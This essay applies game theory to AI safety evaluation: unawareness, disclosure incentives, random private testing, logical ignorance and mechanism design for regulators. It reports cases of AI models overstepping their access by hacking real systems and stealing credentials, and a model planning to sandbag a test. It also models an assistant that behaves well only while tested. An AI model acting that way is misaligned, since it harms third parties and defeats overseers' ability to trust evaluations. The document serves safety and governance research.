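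In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) objects that real unawareness violates the assumption that people know everything true in all states, so the assumption can't be used to refute standard models. Rathke revises the assumption and keeps the single state space. The objection is fair against the first result. But the result about trivial truths doesn't use the assumption, so anyone repairing the model must still explain how an evaluator can know one trivial truth and not another.

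Dekel and colleagues suggest a different solution. A standard model uses the same states to describe how the world might be and how the evaluator thinks it might be. They would give an unaware evaluator separate, less detailed states, in which a statement about the unknown danger is neither true nor false.

### Several state spaces

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) model several people's awareness with multiple state spaces, some richer than others. With two possible dangers, cyber and one other, there are four spaces. The richest has four states, one for each combination of the dangers being present or absent. Two smaller spaces each cover one danger and have two states. The poorest covers neither and has one state. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space that leaves out whatever the poorer space can't describe.

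The true state is in the richest space, but an evaluator that has never thought of the third danger has beliefs only about the cyber space. The developer has beliefs about the richest space, including about what the evaluator is unaware of, but the evaluator assumes that the developer's beliefs are about the cyber space too.

The impossibility proof now fails at step 3. The statement "the evaluator does not know that it is unaware of the third danger" is no longer true in every state, but only in states that can describe the third danger. The evaluator can therefore fail to know this statement and still know all the usual trivial truths.

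*Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) added probabilities. A common prior becomes a family of distributions, one for each space, that agree wherever the spaces overlap. If cyber danger has a total probability of 30% in the richest space, it must also have a probability of 30% in the cyber space. Players can therefore share a prior even if their lists of possibilities differ.

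This weaker kind of agreement allows trades that an ordinary common prior would rule out. Suppose a laboratory offers to sell a model to a rival for $100 million. The model would be worth that price, except that it has a 50% chance of having a flaw that would cost its owner $40 million and, independently, a 50% chance of having a new use that would earn its owner an extra $40 million. The seller has thought of only the flaw, and the rival has thought of only the use. The seller therefore values the model at $80 million and the rival values it at $120 million, so each expects to gain $20 million from the sale. Each also thinks the other values the model at exactly $100 million and is willing to trade without gaining anything.

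Two laboratories may trade with each other only because they have thought of different things, even though their beliefs come from one consistent family of priors.

Heifetz and colleagues proved that it still can't be common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. In the example, a price of $90 million would still suit both sides, but the rival would think the seller was losing $10 million and might look for something it had missed. Meier and Schipper (2014) extended the theorem to infinite spaces in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*.

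*Bayesian games with unawareness and unawareness perfection* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) defines an equilibrium for games with such types and proves that one exists. The less aware players' strategies can be worked out first, because those players don't know that a larger game exists. The more aware players then respond to those strategies.

Meier and Schipper also show that an ordinary Nash equilibrium survives doubts about whether the other players have thought of all their options exactly when no player's action is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. In the release game between two laboratories that know each other to be cautious, both equilibria meet this condition, so it can't be used to choose between them.

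### A third danger

Suppose an evaluator has thought of only two possibilities for any new model, and gives "no danger" a probability of 70% and "cyber danger" 30%. A developer then discovers that its model can hide patterns in ordinary text that change the behaviour of other models trained on that text. The evaluator has never thought of this capability.

If the developer's safety report leaves out the discovery, the evaluator learns nothing from the omission. It would have expected the same report whether the model was safe or posed a cyber danger, so its probabilities stay at 70% and 30%. Unravelling can't begin, because the regulator must first be suspicious of silence on a particular subject.

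An evaluator that had given the third danger a probability of 10% would react differently to a developer's silence. Suppose developers whose models lack the danger can prove this 80% of the time, and developers whose models have the danger always stay silent. Silence would then raise the evaluator's probability from 10% to 36%.

Whether anyone tells the evaluator depends on who would benefit. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, analyse a principal that doesn't know the costs of the agent it hires and hasn't thought of every level those costs could take. If the principal has overlooked only higher costs, some agents may gain by mentioning them, because their own costs then look low. If it has overlooked only lower costs, no agent mentions them. Developers that a government pays for safety work might therefore never tell it that the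 work could be done for less. By the same logic, a developer that can show its model lacks the third danger has a reason to publicise that danger, because its rivals will then have to answer questions about their own models.

An evaluator may also come across the danger itself. Embedded evaluators are the most likely to do so, because they can learn from a document or a conversation about a danger they had no test for.

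### What disclosure changes

Suppose the developer does publish its discovery, with proof. The evaluator then knows that this model has the third danger, but it also has to reconsider every other model, since the evaluator's question now has three possible answers instead of two. Bayes' rule can't supply the new probabilities, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the evaluator had already considered.

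Karni and Vierø's rule, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old states unchanged when someone discovers new ones, just as ordinary updating keeps the ratios between the remaining states unchanged when some are ruled out. The rule follows from the assumption that discovering new states should not change which of two plans someone prefers if the plans' results differ only in the old states. The ratio of "no danger" to "cyber danger" therefore stays at 7 to 3, but the rule does not determine the probability of the third danger.

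| Third danger | No danger | Cyber danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 28.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 24% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% |

The weight can change whether the evaluator inspects. In the inspection game, weak evaluators never inspected because 30% of models were dangerous and they needed a probability of danger above one third to inspect. If inspections are as good at finding the third danger as any other, a weight of 5% raises the total above one third. A weak evaluator would then inspect if it expected enough developers to lie.

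Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the new weight, but they point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't predict anyone's prior either. The comparison is fair, but an evaluator normally forms its prior before a developer reports anything. Here it has to form one just after a developer tells it about the danger, and the developer may have reasons to make the danger sound common or rare. Two evaluators that started with the same 70% and 30% weights could also choose different new weights, so players who shared a prior before the disclosure may not share one afterwards.

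The evaluator must also decide whether the third danger can occur together with cyber danger. The table assumes that it can't. At a weight of 20%, the probability of cyber danger falls from 30% to 24% only because somebody described a different danger. Karni and Vierø have another rule for new actions, such as a new kind of test. The rule divides each old state into finer ones, whose probabilities add up to the old state's. If the evaluator treats the third danger this way, cyber danger stays at 30%, and some of the models with cyber danger have the third danger too. The other 70% divides into models with only the third danger and models with neither. This is more sensible for dangers that can occur together, but it means that the evaluator's old "no danger" meant only "no cyber danger".

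### Tests that developers cannot predict

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues look for a test that would make developers work on capabilities the evaluator has never thought of. Their setup has a finite set F of tasks, scored so that higher is always better. A task about a danger might therefore measure how well an AI model resists misuse. Each task has a weight μ for how much it matters to society. The evaluator is aware of a subset F_E of the tasks and the developer of a subset F_M, and some tasks may be in neither. The evaluator announces how it will test, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then runs the test.

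If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer optimises for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. For any list, they construct an unlisted task important enough to make a different model best overall. This is a worst-case result, so a given list may still work well in practice.

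Their alternative is to draw one task at random from a private collection. The developer then maximises its expected score under its own beliefs, π, about which task will come up. Compared with the best possible model, society loses at most

4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the largest difference between two models' scores on the same task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and society's weights are 50% for cyber tasks, 30% for biology and 20% for the third danger. A developer that expects 60%, 30% and 10% has a TV of 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4. The guarantee is weak, because the loss can never be more than 1 and the formula reaches 1 at a TV of only 0.25.

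Random testing works for the third danger only if the developer thinks the evaluator might know about it. If the developer is sure the evaluator has never thought of this danger, it expects no task that tests for it, and keeping the other tasks secret gives it no reason to work on this one. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep secret which dangers they have considered, as well as the test questions. A published framework that lists the risks to be tested reveals some of this information.

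Developers also learn from each test. A score based on k tasks is less noisy than a score based on one, since its variance is roughly proportional to 1/k, but it reveals more. Truong and colleagues assume here that the developer is aware of every task and starts with beliefs that match society's weights. After t rounds, the maximum loss is

4B × kt / (kt + |F|),

where |F| is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks in all and eight per round, the guarantee is gone after 17 rounds, which is about four months for a weekly leaderboard. With one task per round, it lasts for 133.

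The evaluator can counteract this by using incident reports, users' complaints and reviews of what its tests leave out to correct its collection. Users will probably complain quickly about a chatbot's bad Welsh, but there will be no complaints to learn from when a danger goes unnoticed or causes no harm until it causes a great deal. Correction can also be slow for other reasons. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a large public collection of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

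They tried out the theory in a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. A statistical analysis reduced the questions to eight underlying skills, and the simulation used a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator was aware of only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

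When the evaluator published its test, the outcome for society stayed well below the best possible, no matter how many tasks the test included. When the test was random and private, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible outcome. In a repeated version with 200 rounds, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its tests, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator replaced 10% or 20% of its test distribution each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

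The simulation shows how the incentives work under assumed beliefs, but it is not evidence of what real developers believe. The developer in this model has a prior over only the tasks it is aware of, so being unaware of a task has the same effect on its calculations as assigning the task zero probability. If neither side has thought of a task, no random draw can give the developer a reason to prepare for it.

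### Adding "something else" to the list

A defender of Harsanyi's method could reply that sensible evaluators know their lists are incomplete and can add a catch-all state, "something else", with its own probability. This seems to restore the standard model. Karni and Vierø (2014) developed a formal version in which people have beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences and assign a value to consequences that they can't describe and that may not exist.

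Suppose the evaluator assigns a probability of 63% to "no danger", 27% to "cyber danger" and 10% to "something else". It then runs a hacking test, which a model without dangers passes 95% of the time and a model with cyber danger passes 20% of the time. The model passes. To update its probabilities, the evaluator also needs the probability that a model with "something else" would pass.

| Assumed chance that "something else" passes | No danger after a pass | Cyber danger after a pass | Something else after a pass |
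|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 8% | 2% |

The evaluator can't work out this number, because it depends on what the danger is. The evaluator could assume 95%, arguing that a hacking test has no connection with an unknown danger. But if it makes the same assumption about all its tests, the probability of "something else" stays at 10/63 of the probability of "no danger". However many tests the model passes, the probability of "something else" never falls below its original 10%, and it rises towards 14% as the evaluator rules out cyber danger.

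The developer's behaviour is even harder to interpret. To learn from a safety report, the evaluator would need to know how often developers with "something else" conceal it. That depends on whether they have noticed it, what they gain by concealing it, and how likely they are to get caught. All of these had numbers in the inspection game, but for "something else" the evaluator would have to make them up, and the developer would have to know which numbers the evaluator had chosen.

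When somebody describes the third danger, some of the catch-all's 10% should go to it, since it was one of the things the evaluator had not thought of. But the evaluator must still decide how much to keep for dangers they still haven't thought of.

History may help with the initial weight. If 2 of the last 20 models turned out to be dangerous in a way that was on nobody's list, 10% is a reasonable starting point for the next model. A 10% chance could justify precautions that work against many kinds of danger, such as releasing a model in stages and keeping the ability to withdraw it. The evaluator could consider a range of numbers for the likelihoods instead of inventing one, but would then need a rule for making decisions without a single probability.

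## When the developer has the model but has not examined it

In most of the examples so far, only outsiders had to guess what the developer's model could do. Often the developer has to guess too. When it finishes training a model, it has all the weights, but it may know little more than an outsider about whether the model can, say, carry out a cyberattack from start to finish.

A type space has no obvious way to represent a developer's ignorance of its own model's capabilities, because a type is what a player privately knows. Harsanyi accepted that players may be unsure of their own payoffs and even of the strategies available to them, and he averaged over facts that nobody knows. But he assumed that every player knows its own type. A modeller therefore has to decide what type to assign to a developer that has not tested its model.

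### Weights or test results

Suppose the developer's type is the model's weights. Together with the software that runs them, the weights determine the model's response to any prompt, or at least the probability of each response. The model's score on a fixed set of hacking questions is therefore a mathematical consequence of the weights. A Bayesian player knows every consequence of what it knows, so this developer would know all its model's scores without running any tests. Real developers run tests because they don't know these consequences. Some capabilities also depend on facts outside the weights, such as whether a recipe the model suggests works in a real laboratory.

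*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a similar situation in cryptography, in which one player encrypts a 0 or a 1 and sends the result to another. Only one of the two bits could have produced the encrypted string, so a receiver with unlimited computing power would have complete information, but a receiver with realistic computing power learns nothing from the string. A developer looking at a file of weights is much closer to the second receiver.

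Suppose instead that the type is the set of test results so far. This is more realistic, but it conflicts with Harsanyi's lottery, which draws everyone's type before anyone acts. Say 30% of models are dangerous and a test always reveals whether a model is dangerous. If developers test every model, 30% of them know their model is dangerous and 70% know it is safe. If they test only half, those figures fall to 15% and 35%, and the other 50% don't know. So the common prior over types depends on how much developers test, which is one of the things the game is supposed to predict.

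### Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know. It comes from the law of probability that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Likewise, a perfectly Bayesian developer that is certain of its model's weights must be certain of every score they produce.

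Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons for not knowing what a computer will output. We may not have seen the input, or we may know both the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result. Bayes' rule is designed for the first case, but a developer with an untested model is mostly in the second.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the law so that it applies only once someone has proved that A implies B. A developer could then give a dangerous capability a probability of 30% until it had run the test. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops Hacking's idea into a version of Bayesianism with rules for what a logically ignorant person may believe and how they should respond to learning a logical fact. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, relaxing the law doesn't settle what the probability should be before the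 proof. An evaluator needs that probability to predict a developer's behaviour.

The economist Barton Lipman (1999) took a different approach in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*. He imagines a person choosing between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise it contains $200. Suppose the digit is not a 1. Standard theory predicts that everyone takes the box, because it contains $200 in every logically consistent state of the world. But a real person might well take the $100. Lipman represents such a person as also considering an "impossible" state, in which the digit is a 1.

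A developer that pays to find out whether its model can write malware is like the person in Lipman's theory. It considers two results possible, although the model's weights allow only one. Lipman infers which impossible states a person has in mind from that person's choices, so an evaluator would have to observe some of a developer's choices before using the theory to predict others. The theory also covers only one person. Lipman left the extension to several people for later work, and a type space needs it because each type includes beliefs about the other players.

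Garrabrant and colleagues' solution, logical induction, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Acceptable prices for "this distant digit of π is a 7" settle at about 10 cents long before anyone calculates the digit. A developer using this method could learn how often models of a certain kind have a certain capability.

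The guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also gives no way to choose which questions to think about, which is a developer's main problem when choosing tests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. It also remarks that a working theory of bounded rationality would make any machine-learning experiment unnecessary if the theory already predicted the outcome, but developers still run a great many experiments.

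A related theory does cover decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a choice between a reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to an extremely distant binary digit of π. The only advice Bayesian theory offers is to calculate the digit. Their agent faces a long series of such choices. It keeps testing strategies whose predicted rewards are higher than it expects, and stops trusting those that fall short of their predictions. It eventually learns that the digits average 0.5 and takes the 0.6. When several such agents play a game, though, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself, so the theory predicts very little. It also requires far more repetitions than frontier developers get.

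### A type as the input to a calculation

The closest thing to a usable type space comes from Halpern and Pass (2014). In *Algorithmic Rationality*, they treat a player's type as the input to a program. The player chooses the program and pays for the computation. In their main example, the player sees a large odd number. It gets $2 for correctly saying whether the number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. Only about 3% of odd numbers around 2^100 are prime, but always answering "not prime" would still lose about $27 on average. The player should decline unless it can find the answer for less than $1.

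The player knows the number that is its type, but not whether that number is prime. Similarly, a developer's type could be its model's weights, and the programs could be the tests the developer might run. This resolves the dilemma but requires changes to Harsanyi's theory.

Applying Bayesian Nash equilibrium type by type would reintroduce the assumption of logical omniscience, because the best program for any particular prime number prints "prime" without calculating anything. Halpern and Pass therefore judge a program by its average payoff over all the types the player might have. A developer's testing plan would have to be good on average over all the models the developer might have trained, but it needn't be the best plan for the model the developer has.

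Other standard results also fail. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium if choosing at random takes more effort than making a fixed choice. Contrary to ordinary game theory, an evaluator also can't always get the same outcome by asking players to report their full types, because producing the report may take too much effort.

Halpern and Pass keep the commonly known prior. In their basic version, the players also know how much running each program would reduce their payoff, and working out which program is best does not reduce it. They think this suits players with enough experience of the programs. A developer with a new kind of model lacks that experience.

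### Whether to test

The decision to test is easier to analyse if we ignore the weights and treat whether the model is dangerous as an unknown fact with a known probability. Suppose releasing a model earns the developer 1, a model is dangerous with probability 0.3, and a test costs 0.1 and always reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer does not release a model it finds to be dangerous. Let L be its expected loss if it releases an untested model that turns out to be dangerous.

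1. If the developer tests, it pays 0.1 and releases the model 70% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
2. If it releases without testing, it earns 1 for certain but loses L with probability 0.3. Its expected payoff is 1 − 0.3L.
3. Testing is better if 0.6 > 1 − 0.3L, which means that L must be above 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

L already includes the chance that nobody notices the danger. If only one dangerous release in five had consequences for the developer, the loss from those consequences would have to exceed 6.67.

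For a danger with probability p and a test that costs c, the same steps give L > 1 + c/p. The 1 is the income the developer gives up when it finds a danger, and c/p is what it spends on tests for each danger it finds.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Cost of the test | Loss above which the developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 1.33 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 11 |

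Developers therefore have the least reason to look for rare dangers, unless those dangers would cause them much larger losses than common ones. Weak tests also reduce the incentive. If the test in the original example found only half the dangers, L would have to be above 1.67.

### When ignorance pays

Even a free test is worthwhile only if L is above 1. This is odd because a decision-maker can normally ignore unwanted information, but here the developer can't, because finding a danger stops the release. If L is 0.5, the developer's expected payoff is 0.85 if it releases without a test and 0.7 if it takes a free one, so it would give up as much as 0.15 to avoid the test.

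A law that punishes only developers that knowingly release a dangerous model would give developers a reason not to test their models. So would a law that punishes only false statements, because a developer that has run no tests can truthfully say that it knows of no danger. In Dye's theory, by contrast, the silent managers lacked information by chance. In the inspection game, developers had to lie to get dangerous models through, and 7% of all models were dangerous and passed as safe. If the rules punished only lies, developers that ran no tests could release every dangerous model, 30% of the total, without lying.

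Giving developers credit for testing can backfire as well. Suppose L is 2, so the developer prefers a proper test, which has a payoff of 0.6, to releasing untested, which has a payoff of 0.4. A new rule then halves the loss for any developer that has run a test. A token test that costs 0.02 and never finds anything would give 1 − 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.68, so the developer would switch to it and release all its dangerous models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways a developer could do something like this: putting minimal effort into bringing out dangerous capabilities, skipping the relevant tests, or giving outside testers a weaker version of the model.

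A reward for reporting dangers would work better. If the developer received 0.5 for each danger it found and reported, it would test whenever L was above 0.83. The regulator would have to make sure developers weren't producing dangerous models to collect the reward.

### What developers have missed

These calculations assume that the test always works, but real tests depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full capability. If a better prompt or better tools raise the model's score after release, the developer's original score was too low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that unexpected capabilities, limitations and propensities (what a model tends to do) are often discovered only after deployment. Deliberate underperformance makes the problem worse, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*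 (2025) found that its auditors could not reliably identify models trained to underperform.

The best recent evidence of what a developer knows about its own models is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

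Anthropic audited its models before release but acknowledged that the audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never run a cybersecurity exercise in which there were mixed signs of whether the environment was real and the task had no permitted solution. When it later built a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30% of cases.

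Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the three incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers edited the record to make the environment look more real, Mythos 5 continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

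The fourth incident took place in January 2026. Anthropic had a record of it from then on but did not discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access, which staff found while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Defining a developer's type as "the test results so far" therefore overstates what the developer knows, unless it covers only the results that someone has read.

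These incidents are mainly evidence about propensities. Anthropic already knew its models were good at hacking but misjudged when they would use that ability against real targets. The incidents don't show how often developers underestimate capabilities. Still, a developer that can misjudge its model's behaviour after extensive testing probably has gaps in its knowledge of what the model can do.

### The model as a player

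A test result is even harder to interpret if the model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) therefore treats the model as a player in the game. The paper stresses that the model only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, and doesn't have to be conscious or have real desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved this way when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode.

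In their example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, only if all the code it writes in them is secure, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it gains from writing insecure code in real use. Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the circumstances. It would almost certainly fail at least one test.

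A strategic assistant would do better. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to pick one probability x of writing insecure code. Suppose it gets 1 for each piece of insecure code in real use, and 0 for secure code or for not being used. It then maximises

(1 − x)^1,000 × 10,000x,

which gives x = 1/1,001. If it can always tell tests from real use, it behaves perfectly in every test and writes nothing but insecure code afterwards.

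| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all the tests | Company's probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure code in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

More tests don't always help. An assistant might be unable to recognise a test but likely to see an unmistakable sign of real use once it is deployed. It could pass any number of tests by writing secure code until it saw such a sign. Testing also can't deter harm that the company can't recognise. If the assistant recognises tests, a good result still proves that it can do at least that well, but a bad result doesn't prove that it can't do better.

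In this game, the developer is the uninformed side. It has a 50% prior about the model's aims and tries to learn more from the model's behaviour, much as the evaluator in the inspection game did from the developer's claims. The developer still knows more than outside evaluators, because it can study the training data and the model's internal workings. But even if the developer truthfully reports everything it knows, an evaluator may still not learn whether the model is safe.

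The model may not be fully informed either. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and at first wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. Treating the model as a player who knows its own type could therefore raise the same problem as treating the developer as one.

The evidence that current models behave like strategic players is mixed. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 planned to give some wrong answers because of a rule that high biology scores would prevent its deployment. It then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents.

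### Putting the tests into a larger game

A defender of Harsanyi could reply that his theory doesn't require players to know everything from the start. The game can begin with a random draw that determines whether the AI model is dangerous. The developer doesn't see the outcome, but it can run the test as one of its moves and learn the result during the game. Halpern and Pass suggest the same approach for a player who can't tell whether a number is prime, which is to pretend that a random draw selected either a world where it is prime or a world where it isn't.

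This fixes much of the problem, because the developer's initial type can now consist of things it does know, such as its own L, and no longer depends on its later choices. The game also makes definite predictions. Suppose L is spread evenly between 0 and 4 across developers, and outsiders can't see who has tested. Out of 1,200 models, developers test 800 and release the 560 that are safe. They release the remaining 400 without testing them, and 120 of those are dangerous. A regulator should therefore put the probability that a released model is dangerous at 120/960, or 12.5%. If it learns that the developer ran no test, it should raise that to 30%.

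The larger game can also include testing in stages. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) considers players who stop a calculation partway once they have learned enough. If the first 0.03 of spending on a test settled the question for half of all models, the average cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.065, and developers would test whenever L was above 1.22.

But the developer has to know how good a test is before deciding whether to run it or what a clean result means. If a test finds 90% of dangers, a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 4%. If it finds 30%, the probability falls only to 23%. Any estimate of the detection rate will tend to be too high, because it relies on models already known to be dangerous, whose dangers were easy enough for somebody to find. If the model can recognise the test, the detection rate also depends on the model's strategy and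 may be zero, in which case the test is not worth paying for at any value of L.

Choosing among many possible tests is a hard calculation. The larger game assumes that the developer has already done it and has also worked out how long to spend on it. Like Harsanyi's original, the larger game also leaves out any capability that nobody has thought of.

The larger game also weakens Harsanyi's argument for a common prior, which assumed that rational people with the same information assign the same probabilities. A developer and an evaluator who both have a model's complete weights can reasonably disagree about what it can do if they have tried different prompts. Harsanyi could count each test result as new information and require agreement only before the first test. But the two sides would then need to assign the same probability of danger to an untested model with exactly those weights, and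 none of the theories of logical ignorance determines what that probability should be.

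## Rules for evaluators and regulators that do not rest on a shared prior

A developer and an evaluator may never agree on how likely an untested model is to be dangerous, but an evaluator that can choose the rules may find some that work without such an agreement. Economists call the search for good rules mechanism design. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as "game theory run in reverse", because the designer starts from the outcome it wants and looks for a game that produces it in equilibrium. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, defines a mechanism as the messages each player can send and a function that turns every combination of messages into an outcome.

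The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) has a simple example. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika gains by naming more than her value and Peter by naming less. If each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, then in the best equilibrium Erika asks for $450 when she values the piano at $300, and Peter offers about $417 when he values it at $500, so they miss a trade that would have helped both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism does better on average, as long as both can walk away and nobody subsidises them.

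The revelation principle lets their proof cover every mechanism. Any equilibrium of any mechanism can be reproduced by a mechanism in which each player privately reports its type to a trusted intermediary, who then does whatever that type would have done in the equilibrium. Nobody gains by misreporting, because nobody gained by acting like another type in the original game. The designer therefore only has to search among mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. In the inspection game, a developer with a dangerous model would admit the danger to the intermediary, who would make a false safety claim on its behalf 29% of the time, so just as many dangerous models would get through as before.

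A designer can also let players reveal their types by choosing from a menu. According to a summary by the blogger aritang, the economist Roland Fryer proposed in March 2026 that AI companies choose between two tracks. The first gives a company lighter duties if it gives a certified auditor full access. The second lets it disclose nothing but makes it strictly liable for any harm. A safe company should prefer the first track, and a company with something to hide should prefer the second, but some companies don't know whether they are safe.

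### Wilson's complaint

Erika and Peter can work out their equilibrium prices only if both know how the piano's possible values are distributed. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson complained that game theory relies too heavily on such assumptions. He argued that the rules of trade may be common knowledge, but one player's probabilities about another's preferences are not. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) add that theoretically optimal mechanisms are often too complicated to use, so practitioners choose simpler ones.

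Some optimal mechanisms rely on these assumptions to an absurd degree. In the earlier table of correlated types, a developer with a safe model thought a strong test 70% likely, and a developer with a dangerous one thought it 20% likely. If everyone later learns whether the test was strong, a regulator could require every developer that claims its model is safe to take a bet that wins 3 if the test was strong and loses 7 if it was weak. A developer with a safe model expects to break even (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0). A developer with a dangerous model expects to lose 5 (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 7 = −5), which outweighs the 1 it could gain from a false claim. All developers would therefore tell the truth without any inspection.

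The bet works only if the regulator knows each type's exact beliefs. If developers with safe models thought a strong test only 60% likely, they would expect to lose 1 each time they told the truth. If developers with dangerous models also thought a strong test 70% likely, the bet would deter nobody. In auction theory, similar bets let a seller take the buyers' entire gain. Bergemann and Morris report that the economist Zvika Neeman showed how much these results depend on a bidder's beliefs revealing its preferences.

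### Rules that work for every belief

When the players have less common knowledge, a modeller has to include more types, so a rule that works whatever the players believe must work on every type space. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), compare two requirements for such a rule. The Bayesian requirement is that honest reporting is each type's best choice given its beliefs. The stricter "ex post" requirement is that honest reporting is best whatever the other players' types turn out to be, as long as they report honestly too.

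A rule that meets the ex post requirement works on every type space, since beliefs don't matter to a player whose best choice is always the same. Bergemann and Morris prove that if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of facts, or can set payments without restriction, other rules can work on every type space only when an ex post rule can too. This holds even for rules that ask the players about their beliefs. If the payments have to balance, another rule can sometimes work on every type space even though no ex post rule does. When each player's payoff depends only on its own type, Bergemann and Morris show that the ex post requirement amounts to making honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

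A regulator that wants developers to report every dangerous model wants one specific outcome in each case. It can therefore look directly for a rule that makes honest reporting in the developer's interest, whatever the developer believes.

### An announced inspection rate

In the inspection game, a developer gains by lying about a dangerous model only if the evaluator catches fewer than 20% of false claims. That threshold doesn't depend on the share of models that are dangerous. The share mattered only because the evaluator used it to decide whether to inspect. If the evaluator instead commits in advance to catching at least 20% of false claims, the developer no longer gains by lying, regardless of the share or anyone's beliefs about it.

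To reach 20%, strong evaluators have to inspect 4/9 of safety claims, or slightly more, since the developer is indifferent at exactly 4/9. They inspected the same share in the original equilibrium, but without committing to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) finds the same pattern in a game with many rounds and a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, the other side obeys the law while inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking it. The idea goes back to Michael Maschler, who worked with Harsanyi on the disarmament project.

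The table gives the results for 2,400 models. The figures without a commitment assume that both sides know the share of dangerous models.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Dangerous models passing as safe, no commitment | Inspections, no commitment | Dangerous models passing as safe, announced rate | Inspections, announced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 0 | 0 | 507 |
| 30% | 168 | 420 | 0 | 373 |
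| 60% | 96 | 240 | 0 | 213 |

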